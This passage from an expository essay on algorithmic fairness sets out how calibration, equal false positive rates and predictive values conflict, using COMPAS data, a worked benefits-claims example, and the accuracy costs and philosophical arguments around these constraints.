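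The condition is easy to check because it concerns the scores rather than people's unknown true risks. Camp found that COMPAS scores meet it for Black and white defendants. The benefits example does not meet it, because group A has five times as many claims as group B at a score of 0.5 but only two and a half times as many at 0.8. This difference is how the two groups can have equal true positive rates at a threshold of 0.8.

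Camp also showed that at each threshold, either the ratio of false negative rates is at least the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false positive rates is at least the ratio of the groups' shares of negatives. On ProPublica's counts, the minimum ratio is about 1.31 for false negative rates and 1.25 for false positive rates. The observed ratios were 1.70 and 1.91, so these minimums again account for only part of the disparity.

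### Calibrating the score and equalising errors at the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that a court can sometimes have both calibrated scores and equal error rates, if the error rates are measured on the decisions based on those scores. Many readers took the theorems to mean that a court must choose between the two.

Under the equalised odds rule in the table, 80% of flagged claims are incorrect in group A and 50% in group B. Among unflagged claims, 32% are incorrect in group A and about 10.5% in group B. Suppose the agency replaces each claim's old score with the rate for flagged or unflagged claims in its group. Claims from group A then score 0.8 or 0.32, and claims from group B score 0.5 or 0.105. These new scores are calibrated within each group by construction. An inspector who checks every claim scoring 0.5 or higher, whatever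 the group, will flag the same claims as before, with an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 60% in both groups.

Whether this method works depends on the cut-off. Reich and Vijaykumar proved that some calibrated score will lead to a given set of decisions if and only if, in each group, the share of positives is at least the cut-off among people who are flagged and below it among those who are not. They set the cut-off at k / (k + 1) for a decision-maker who considers a false positive k times as bad as a false negative, so an agency that considers both errors equally bad would use 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.8, the method fails in this example because no rule with equal error rates can flag anyone and still reach a PPV of 80% in group B. More informative data make the method more likely to work because they enlarge the set of error rates that both groups can reach.

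The method removed the racial disparities in error rates in the Broward data while keeping the scores calibrated, using a cut-off of 0.54. This doesn't contradict Pleiss and colleagues, because they tried to equalise average scores rather than the error rates of decisions.

Reich and Vijaykumar also tested a lending example, using survey data to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Repayment was the positive outcome, so equal true positive rates meant that people who would repay had the same chance of a loan regardless of education. If refusal were treated as the positive prediction instead, this would be equality of false positive rates. Among applicants who would repay, the most accurate model approved 79.5% of those with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method approved 72.7% of each group, and the lender's loss rose from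 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive features out of the data was worse for both groups and the lender, with approval rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a loss of 0.591.

This reconciliation has drawbacks. PPVs still differ, as the identity requires, and the method assigns some scores partly at random. It also makes the score less informative by design. Some claims in group B that used to score 0.8 now score 0.5, and an inspector with access to the original file would have good reason to treat them differently from other claims that score 0.5. The error rates also match only at the cut-off the designer planned for. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the guarantee to a range of cut-offs, but fewer error rates are then feasible and the scores become less accurate.

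### Settling for nearly equal

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how much the conflict matters if small differences are acceptable. For one set of standards, they found a simple answer. Suppose that two groups' FPRs, FNRs and overall accuracies may each differ by at most γ, and that their base rates differ by d. The share of all conceivable combinations of FPR and FNR that can meet these limits is

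4γ / d − 4γ² / d²

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates 20 points apart, the share is 75%. It falls to zero as the tolerance does. The formula counts useless rules as well as good ones, so it measures how tight the constraints are, not how easy it is to build a suitable model.

They had no such formula for FPR, FNR and PPV, the combination at issue in Broward County, so they used a computational search. Five datasets from education, lending, health and the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey gave them 16 outcomes to predict and 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute. For each pairing, they searched for a set of people to flag that would keep all three rates nearly equal across groups without reducing the PPV, which they capped at 70% in the main experiment. They found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairings.

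Base rates near 50% made suitable sets easier to find. The researchers found some for predicting long commutes by race, even though the base rates ranged from 49% to 69%. They found none for results on a German test in Ukraine, where the rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. They concluded that, with a 5-point tolerance, workable solutions remained when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20.

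The 29 successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because the search used the true outcomes to decide whom to flag, which no real decision-maker can do. They show that a suitable set of people exists, but not that a model could identify them in advance. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a model is an open problem.

A fixed tolerance is also easier to meet when a rule flags few people, because two low false positive rates can differ by less than the tolerance even if one is several times the other. In the diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, the search succeeded only for lists of 5% to 10% of patients.

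Dai and Xiao (2025) draw on such findings in *Embracing Contradiction* to argue that developers should keep conflicting measures and agree on tolerances for each, because dropping a measure also drops the moral view behind it. They say Bell and colleagues studied 18 datasets, but the number was five. Their proposal doesn't settle how large the tolerances should be, and people who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about that too.

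### A budget for imbalance

The theorems establish that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the amount. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so it may be miscalibrated within each group. They then prove that

imbalance among negatives + imbalance among positives + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

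Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores, and miscalibration is the difference between their rates of positives at the same score. Each term's weight is larger where there are more people and the groups are more evenly mixed. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (0 or 1). The last factor is one group's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget.

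In the benefits example, the mean squared error is 0.134. Group A accounts for 71% of incorrect claims and 38% of correct ones, a difference of 0.33, so the budget is about 0.044. The miscalibration term is zero because the scores are calibrated within each group. About 90% of the remaining imbalance falls on people with correct claims and 10% on people with incorrect ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows from this identity. If all three kinds of unfairness are zero, the budget must be zero, so either the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal. The identity also implies that an intervention that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only shift unfairness from one kind to another, and one that makes the score less accurate adds to the total. Losing group A's files equalised the false positive rates but raised the budget from 0.044 to 0.053. Elzayn and Goldin found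 a similar pattern on benchmark data, where many fairness interventions mostly exchanged one violation for another.

The budget is a net figure. Its terms can be positive or negative, so a disadvantage to group A among negatives can cancel a disadvantage to group B among positives, and the harm to individuals may be larger than the total. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict does not always arise for outcomes with more than two values, such as an amount of money. They construct an imperfect predictor for such an outcome that is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

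### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle the matter

Matsui Smola and Smola ask whether a rule that passed enough tests would count as fair. Their main theorem covers any finite list of criteria that each compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a rule that satisfies every criterion on the list will still fail some other criterion.

The geometric argument represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A criterion holds if the arrow has no component in its direction. When every criterion on a given list holds, the arrow is at right angles to all of them but still has some length. A new criterion in the arrow's direction must therefore fail. For error rates, the same argument applies to the data for positives or negatives separately. Unlike the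 earlier theorems, this one doesn't require unequal base rates.

Under assumptions about how smoothly the groups differ, adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the largest violation that could remain, though no number of criteria guarantees that it reaches zero.

The theorem is a weaker objection to equal false positive rates than the conflicts with PPV or calibration. It guarantees that the groups will differ on some measure outside the list, but that measure could be one nobody has reason to care about, such as the average length of claimants' surnames. Chouldechova's identity, by contrast, shows a conflict between equal false positive rates and a standard that Northpointe and many criminologists were prepared to defend.

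## What the constraint costs in accuracy, and who pays

An agency can always equalise false positive rates, but doing so usually means flagging different people from those it would choose on risk alone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which people a court would flag under the constraint and estimated what it would lose by the change.

### One threshold, or one for each group

They measure the value of a rule in crimes prevented. Each true positive adds one unit, and each person flagged, rightly or wrongly, costs c units, where c is between 0 and 1:

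utility = true positives − c × people flagged

For a court, c is the harm of jailing one person, measured in violent crimes. Detaining someone whose risk is p has an average net benefit of p − c, which is positive only if p is greater than c. The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and nobody else. This calculation doesn't depend on group membership, so the best rule is a single threshold for everybody.

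If the court must also equalise FPRs, the best rule is a separate threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument:

1. Take a rule that equalises the rates but does not use a threshold within one of the groups. In that group, it must flag some people while passing over others who are riskier.
2. Stop flagging some of the less risky people and flag the same number of the riskier ones instead. The first set contains more negatives than the second, so the group's FPR falls.
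3. Bring the rate back up by flagging some of the less risky people again. The rule now flags more people than it did at the start, but the same number of negatives.
4. The net addition therefore consists entirely of positives, each of whom adds 1 − c units. The original rule was not the best.

In the benefits example, the agency might flag 40 of group A's claims that score 0.5 while passing over 100 that score 0.8. Each batch contains 20 correct claims. Flagging the second batch instead of the first would leave the FPR unchanged but catch 80 incorrect claims instead of 20.

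The argument also works if the court allows a gap in false positive rates up to some tolerance, because the exchange never changes the FPR. The argument assumes that risk varies continuously, so the court never has to choose at random among people with equal scores.

This measure of utility treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful, although jailing the only carer of young children does more damage than jailing someone without dependants. It also excludes long-term effects, which is why Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it "immediate" utility.

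### The cost in the benefits example

Suppose the agency sets c at 0.6, so a check is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be incorrect. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | FPR, A and B | Correct claims checked, A and B | Incorrect claims caught, A and B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 15%, 3.75% | 75, 30 | 300, 120 | 105 |
| Best rule with equal FPRs | 15%, 15% | 75, 120 | 300, 161 | 67.5 |
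| Group A brought down to B's rate | 3.75%, 3.75% | 19, 30 | 75, 120 | 48.75 |
| Equal FPRs, same number of checks as one threshold | 11.25%, 11.25% | 56, 90 | 225, 154 | 63.75 |

With one threshold, the agency checks only the claims that score 0.8. The best rule with equal FPRs is the earlier one with separate thresholds. It changes nothing for group A and adds 131 checks in group B, on claims that score 0.5 or 0.2. The extra checks find about 41 incorrect claims and burden 90 people whose claims were correct. The agency now checks claims from group B that are only 20% likely to be incorrect, while leaving unchecked 250 claims from group A that are 50% likely to be incorrect.

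Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for equality that comes from making some people worse off and nobody better off. The constraint does this here among people with correct claims, because those in group B face four times as many checks as before while those in group A face the same number.

The agency could also meet the constraint without extra checks on group B, by checking only a random quarter of group A's claims that score 0.8. This would spare 56 people with correct claims and harm nobody in group B, but it would miss another 225 incorrect claims. At c = 0.6, missing those claims is worse than making the extra checks on group B. At c = 0.7, the single threshold still picks the same claims, but the best way to equalise the rates is to check fewer claims from group A. Whether the constraint relieves one group or burdens the other therefore depends partly on how much weight the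 agency gives to the burden of a check.

The example is also exaggerated because its scores take only a few distinct values. If risk varied smoothly, the agency would lose almost nothing by moving both thresholds slightly, because it would gain or lose little on claims near the threshold whichever way it decided them. The best rule would then raise the threshold for group A as well as lower it for group B, and some people in group A would benefit.

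The result is similar if the agency has staff for exactly 525 checks, the number that the single threshold requires. With equal false positive rates, the agency checks 19 fewer people with correct claims in group A and 60 more in group B, and it catches 379 incorrect claims instead of 420.

### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on ProPublica's data. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years of their assessment or spent two years out of custody without such an arrest. They trained their own risk model on all the available information except race, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, about the share with a medium or high COMPAS score.

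A single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the results of imposing a fairness constraint instead.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
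| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here describes detained defendants whom the single threshold would have released. Because the number of detainees is fixed, an equal number of higher-risk defendants are released instead.

To equalise FPRs without changing the number of detainees, a court has to raise the threshold for Black defendants and lower it for white defendants. This helps Black defendants who would not have reoffended and harms their white counterparts. It also harms the victims of the additional crimes, though the study does not estimate who they would be.

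The 7% estimate is less certain than the theorem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues averaged it over 100 random divisions of the data, each with only about 1,000 people in the test set, and gave no margin of error. The estimate also compares the constrained rule with the best single threshold, not with the decisions Broward's judges made, so it doesn't show whether crime would rise or fall if a court replaced its judges' decisions with the constrained rule.

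### When a lender bears the cost

When the decision is whether to refuse a loan, equal FPRs mean that people who would repay are equally likely to be refused, whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups, to estimate what this would cost a lender. They assumed that the lender breaks even on a group of borrowers if 82% of them don't default.

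A lender earns the most profit by setting a separate threshold for each group. With one threshold for everyone, it earns 99.3% of that maximum, but Black applicants who would not default find it much harder to get a loan than white applicants who would not default. Equalising their chances reduces profit to 92.8% of the maximum, equalised odds reduces it to 80.2%, and demographic parity reduces it to 69.8%.

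Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this loss. An unconstrained lender may find it unprofitable to learn which members of a small group are creditworthy, so members are refused loans and can do nothing to improve the lender's predictions. Under the constraint, the lender has to approve more of them despite not knowing which are creditworthy, which gives it a reason to collect better information. This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge of levelling down. It works when the lender absorbs the loss, but the best constrained rule usually also tightens lending to the groups that previously had the better chances, so some of their creditworthy members lose loans too.

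Requiring equal predictive values, the standard that Northpointe defended, also reduces accuracy. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used statistics on credit scores for white and Black borrowers. The most accurate rule was right 88.2% of the time, but 91% of the white applicants it approved would repay, compared with 79% of the Black applicants it approved. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid also differed between the groups. Equalising both quantities reduced accuracy to 86.8%. This loss isn't comparable with Hardt and colleagues' figures, which measure profit.

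### Why one threshold gives unequal rates even when base rates are equal

Equal FPRs can conflict with a single threshold even when groups have the same base rate, whereas the impossibility theorems about calibration and predictive values apply only when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at high risk. A single threshold produced more detentions and a higher FPR in that population.

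The FPR counts negatives at every level of risk at or above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group. A hypothetical third group of claimants, C, has the same 20% base rate as group B. It submits 300 claims that score 0.5, 100 that score 0.2 and 600 that score 0.05. If the agency checks claims that score 0.8 or more, the FPR is zero in group C and 3.75% in group B. If it checks claims that score 0.5 or more, the FPR is 18.75% in group C and about 6.9% in group B. The agency applies the same threshold to both groups in each case, but which group has the higher FPR depends on the threshold it chooses.

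Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal person is the one at the threshold, whose treatment reveals the decision-maker's standard. Everyone above the threshold is infra-marginal, and the number of these people can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to that standard. Researchers who study police officers or judges cannot observe thresholds and have to infer them from averages, but an auditor with access to an algorithm can read the threshold directly.

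A shared threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the detention threshold is 30%. The decision-maker uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants are detained. An auditor therefore needs to know how the scores were made as well as where the threshold lies. The mathematics does not settle the moral question of whether a gap that comes only from different distributions of risk is unfair.

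### How a designer imposes the constraint

The simplest method adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues explain it with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. As the agency lowers its threshold, it flags more claims of both kinds and moves up and to the right along the curve. Group A's curve passes through (15%, 60%) and (40%, 85%), and group B's passes through (3.75%, 60%) and (6.9%, 72.5%).

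To equalise FPRs, the designer draws a vertical line at the chosen rate and reads off the threshold where it crosses each group's ROC curve. At an FPR of 15%, the TPR is 60% for group A and about 81% for group B. If scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

Equalised odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and their curves may not cross at a useful one. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising. An agency that chooses between two thresholds by lottery can reach any point on the straight line between them, and with enough mixing it can reach any point below the curve. The best point both groups can reach is then on whichever curve is lower. Group A's curve is below group B's throughout, so the agency has to discard some of what it knows about group B and classify everyone, in Hardt and colleagues' words, "as poorly as the hardest group".

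One objection to the lottery, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out, is that members of one group may have no access to the odds that the rule offers to another. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports better results from gathering more information about some people before deciding on them. Separate thresholds raise a legal problem even without a lottery. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that race-specific thresholds would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of constitutional review, in an American court.

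A designer can instead build the constraint into training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned the problem into a series of ordinary learning problems with weighted examples. Their method works by putting a price on unfairness:

1. Write the constraint as a limit on how far each group's FPR may be from the overall rate.
2. Attach a price to each limit, starting with equal prices.
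3. Train a rule to minimise its errors plus the priced violations. If group A's rate is too high, this means that wrongly flagging someone in group A counts as a more serious error, so an ordinary learning algorithm can do the job with reweighted examples.
4. Raise the price of the limits that the rule breaks, lower the others, and train again.
5. After many rounds, keep all the rules and pick one at random for each decision.

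The procedure is a game in which one player chooses decision rules and the other sets penalties for violating the constraint. The average of their moves approaches an equilibrium, where the random mixture of rules has close to the lowest training error that the constraint allows. The designer needs to know people's groups during training but not when the rule makes decisions, so the method can avoid explicit group thresholds. It can't handle equal predictive values in the same way, because the people over whom a predictive value is calculated change with each new rule. The false positive rate is always calculated over everyone whose true outcome is negative, whatever the rule decides.

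In the benefits example, an unconstrained agency treats a wrongful check as a loss of 0.6 units in either group. To choose the best rule with equal FPRs, it would have to count that loss as 1.4 units in group A and 0.1 in group B, which puts the threshold at about 0.78 for group A and exactly 0.2 for group B. Under the constraint, the agency therefore acts as if a wrongful check on someone in group B hardly mattered.

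The tolerance in such software may be looser than it appears. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard descriptions of these methods, notes that with one version the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the user enters. That version compares each group's rate with the overall rate. If the user enters 0.05, one group may be 5 percentage points above the overall rate and the other 5 below, which puts them 10 points apart.

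### When the cost shrinks or disappears

A perfect predictor has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it satisfies the constraint without losing accuracy. Better information can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to the constraint long before predictions are perfect, particularly if it concerns the group for which predictions are worse.

Suppose the agency obtains payroll records that help it judge group A's 375 claims that score 0.8. It can now see that 300 of them are 95% likely to be incorrect and the other 75 only 20% likely. The base rates are still 50% and 20%. With a single threshold of 0.6, group A's FPR drops from 15% to 3%, just below group B's 3.75%. Utility rises from 105 to 135 units, and equalising the rates now lowers it by less than one unit instead of 37.5. With the rates equalised, people with correct claims in group A face about 19 checks instead of 75, and nobody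 in group B faces an extra one.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also recommend collecting more data, and mention two other ways to reduce harm without separate thresholds. A court can raise the threshold for everyone, which reduces wrongful detentions in every group. It can also make the consequences of a flag milder, for example with supervision in the community instead of jail.

The constraint can sometimes make decisions more accurate when the training data misrepresent one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) showed this for equal true positive rates in granting a benefit, such as a loan. With the labels swapped, the result applies to equal false positive rates in imposing a burden, such as a check.

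Suppose that the most accurate rule would leave half of each group's claims unchecked and that it errs on 10% of the claims in each group. The records for group A are accurate, but half of group B's correct claims are recorded as incorrect. Of the group B claims that the rule would leave unchecked, 90% are correct but only 45% are recorded as correct. A learner fitted to these records will therefore flag every claim from group B. If it must equalise false positive rates, it can flag every group B claim only by flagging every group A claim too, which would be a serious mistake according to group A's accurate records. As long as group A is large enough, the learner does better by applying the most accurate rule to both groups, despite the bad data.

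The method works because the errors in the records fall on correct claims at random. The claims still recorded as correct are therefore a representative sample of all correct claims, so the best rule has equal FPRs both on the biased data and in reality. Blum and Stangl proved that the constraint recovers the best rule at any level of this bias short of complete, if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below a third. Equalised odds fails here because the mislabelled claims distort the TPR in group B.

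These conditions are demanding, because the groups must have equal base rates and the mistakes must be of the right kind. Missed reoffenders, for instance, are recorded as negatives, and equalising the recorded FPRs could then make the true ones less equal. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of data, but only where the most accurate rule is already fair and is also robust in a technical sense. If the most accurate rule has a real gap in FPRs, as in the benefits example, closing the gap still reduces accuracy.

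### Measurements from 2026

Recent experiments give mixed results on how much accuracy is lost in practice when fairness constraints are enforced. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard software version of Hardt and colleagues' method to eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Two of the eight used the same law school data. Each evaluation included two or three models, giving 21 combinations of evaluation and model. Narla tested demographic parity and equalised odds, not equal FPRs alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about that constraint.

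Imposing equalised odds narrowed the gap in error rates in 15 of the 21 combinations and widened it in the other six. Imposing demographic parity narrowed the gap in the share of people flagged in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had exceeded 20 percentage points. Where the gap had been below 5 points, the constraint widened it in three cases out of four. In agricultural lending, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. An agency whose rates are already close may therefore do harm by adjusting them.

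Most of the failures at the upper end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and these tiny groups determined the size of the gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the constraint helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on.

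The loss of accuracy under demographic parity varied widely. On the law school data, three models closed almost the whole gap between groups, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy while the others lost about 15 and 16. On the COMPAS and census data, the loss was at most 3.5 points. The constrained models were also optimized for a different measure, balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight however rare either is, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would have required another set of unconstrained models.

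The same problem affects the study's most striking case of levelling down. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The adjustment made these rates almost equal, which would look like a success to anyone who checked only the ratio. But it did so by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted.

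Results like these mix the unavoidable loss from a constraint with the shortcomings of a particular method. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) found that none of the methods it compared was consistently the best on a well-known income dataset. To separate the two sources of loss, researchers estimate a frontier, the highest accuracy that any rule could reach at each size of gap. In the benefits example, where the frontier is measured in utility, requiring equal FPRs lowers utility by 37.5 units, while allowing a gap of 5 percentage points lowers it by 17.5. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) offers a method for choosing a point on this trade-off after training, with theory that covers equal FPRs.

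Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimated the frontier without training a fair model. They start from soft labels, which give the probability that each case is positive instead of a yes or no. From these they calculate the best threshold for each group under a given penalty for unfairness, then adjust the penalty until the gap between groups is as small as they want. They did this for demographic parity and equal TPRs, and swapping the positive and negative labels turns the equal TPR constraint into equal FPRs.

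They compared their frontier with four existing methods, including Agarwal and colleagues', on simulated data, images and the income dataset. Three made more errors than the frontier at the same gap. The fourth appeared to beat it on demographic parity, but that method calculates a theoretical limit that real rules may be unable to reach. Several methods also fell short of the best possible accuracy even without a fairness constraint, so part of the loss that people attribute to fairness may come from poor training.

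The frontier is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. For the images, Sharma and colleagues took these from about 50 human judgements of each picture, but the groups were categories of picture, not of people. For the income data they had to use a model's estimates, and if those are less accurate for one group, the estimated loss of accuracy from treating that group fairly will be wrong too.

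## Is a difference in false positive rates unfair?

A court or agency might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy if a gap in false positive rates (FPRs) were unfair in itself. The argument that such a gap is unfair runs as follows:

1. People whom a rule wrongly flags bear a burden they do not deserve.
2. These burdens should not fall more heavily on the innocent members of one group than on those of another.
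3. A group's FPR measures how heavily the burdens fall on its innocent members.
4. FPRs should therefore be equal.

"Innocent" here means only that a person's true outcome is negative, as when a claimant has filed a correct claim. Supporters of the argument rarely state the claim about measurement, but much of the philosophical dispute depends on it.

### Burdens and the people who bear them

A flag does not always burden the person flagged. Castro, in *Just Machines*, imagines a court that offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences than women, so an accurate rule offers unneeded counselling to a larger share of the men who would not have offended than of the women who would not have. These men can decline it, and Castro sees no unfairness to anyone. A defender of equal false positive rates can accept this and limit the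 argument to flags that impose a burden, such as detention or a delayed payment.

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives a harder example, in which the authorities pay cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalising FPRs would require a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones. The defender might answer that when a flag brings a benefit, false negative rates should be equal instead. But COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, so equalising that rate would also move money from Black defendants to white ones.

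*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) discusses an objection to the claim about innocent members of different groups. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would add up the effects on a whole minority group, including people whom the rule never scores. About half of violent crime takes place within racial groups, so detaining more Black defendants may protect Black victims.

Hellman replies with an invented exam that gives a C to 22 of 38 well-prepared men but only 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Badly prepared men who never sat the exam may benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. This answers the claim that one person's gain cancels an unfairness to another, but it doesn't show that a court should ignore victims when deciding what to do overall.

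### Whether the rate measures anyone's risk

Long argues that the FPR does not measure the risk that anyone faces. In his main example, a teacher grades papers that each deserve either an A or a B. Section 1 of the class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and a fifth of the Bs in each section are mistakes. The teacher therefore misgrades 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40%).

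Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. If the teacher had marked section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were mistakes, its false positive rate would still be only 15%, but 25% of its Bs would be wrong, so Filbert should prefer section 2. Long concludes that the gap in false positive rates is not enough to make the procedure unfair, because a higher rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, and without such a reason nobody has a complaint about the procedure.

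The 20%, however, is the chance of a mistake once a paper has received a B. Students who deserve an A and are still waiting for their grades face a 10% or 40% chance of a mistake, if all they know is their section. Whether moving would help them depends on something the numbers leave open:

- If the teacher ignores sections, the A papers in section 2 must look weaker on average. Filbert's paper would then have got a B anywhere.
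- If the A papers in the two sections look alike, the teacher must be marking section 2 down because of its record. Filbert would then have good reason to move.

As Long says, a difference in false positive rates therefore isn't enough to establish unfairness. But it does mean that innocent people in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged than innocent people in another, and that difference in risk might have an unfair cause.

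Long explains the appeal of equal FPRs by comparing them to a lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them must stay behind. A fair lottery gives each person a one in five chance of exclusion, so on average it excludes the same share of men and women. But when the organisers don't know who is short enough, they can only weigh the evidence about each person.

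A defender can reply that fairness sometimes depends on facts the decision-maker lacks. The philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, whom Hellman cites, hold that people should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Evidence can mislead more often about marginalized people. Someone with irregular work and little money may look like a high risk without being one, and a court that follows the evidence faithfully will then make more mistakes about innocent people in poorer groups.

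### What the argument implies for human decisions

Long denies that fairness requires equal false positive rates but thinks it requires calibration, provided the same threshold is appropriate for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that ordinary hiring decisions that most people consider fair would be unfair under this requirement.

He imagines a committee with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee judges both sexes equally well, recognising 90% of the qualified applicants and rejecting 90% of the unqualified ones.

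| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of unqualified applicants judged qualified | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those judged qualified who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. They would find no bias in this committee, because changing the name would not affect its verdict. Yet the committee's verdicts are badly calibrated, since a favourable verdict is far more reliable for a man than for a woman. If fairness required calibration, the committee would be treating men unfairly and could remedy this by giving them extra points for being men, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds hard to believe.

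He considers several reasons for judging COMPAS differently, including that it is software, that courts impose harms while employers offer benefits, and that courts belong to the state, but he finds none of them persuasive. He also uses Long's own argument to object to calibration. An unqualified man has no reason to wish he were a woman, because his chance of a favourable verdict would still have been 10%.

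Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that people should hold software and human decision-makers to the same standard, but less sure what that standard is. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, a later version of the argument, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) accepts that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness. The hiring case is weak support for equal FPRs, because tests with swapped names check whether the same file gets the same treatment, not whether FPRs are equal. COMPAS would pass such a test because it doesn't use race, even though its FPRs are unequal.

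### A perfect predictor that fails almost every test

Long's argument relies on base rates differing between groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) shows that false positive rates can differ under an ideal predictor even when base rates are equal.

Each person in his example receives a coin at random and goes at random to room A or room B. A label on the coin gives its chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this number as a risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

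| Measure (heads is positive) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Ratio of these two rates | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Overall error | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |
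| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Calibration holds in both rooms, but the other ten measures differ between them. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which is the infra-marginality problem again. Since the predictor treats nobody unfairly, Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equality on any of the ten measures.

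He grants that rooms are not like races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect their coins. But one counterexample refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal false positive rates.

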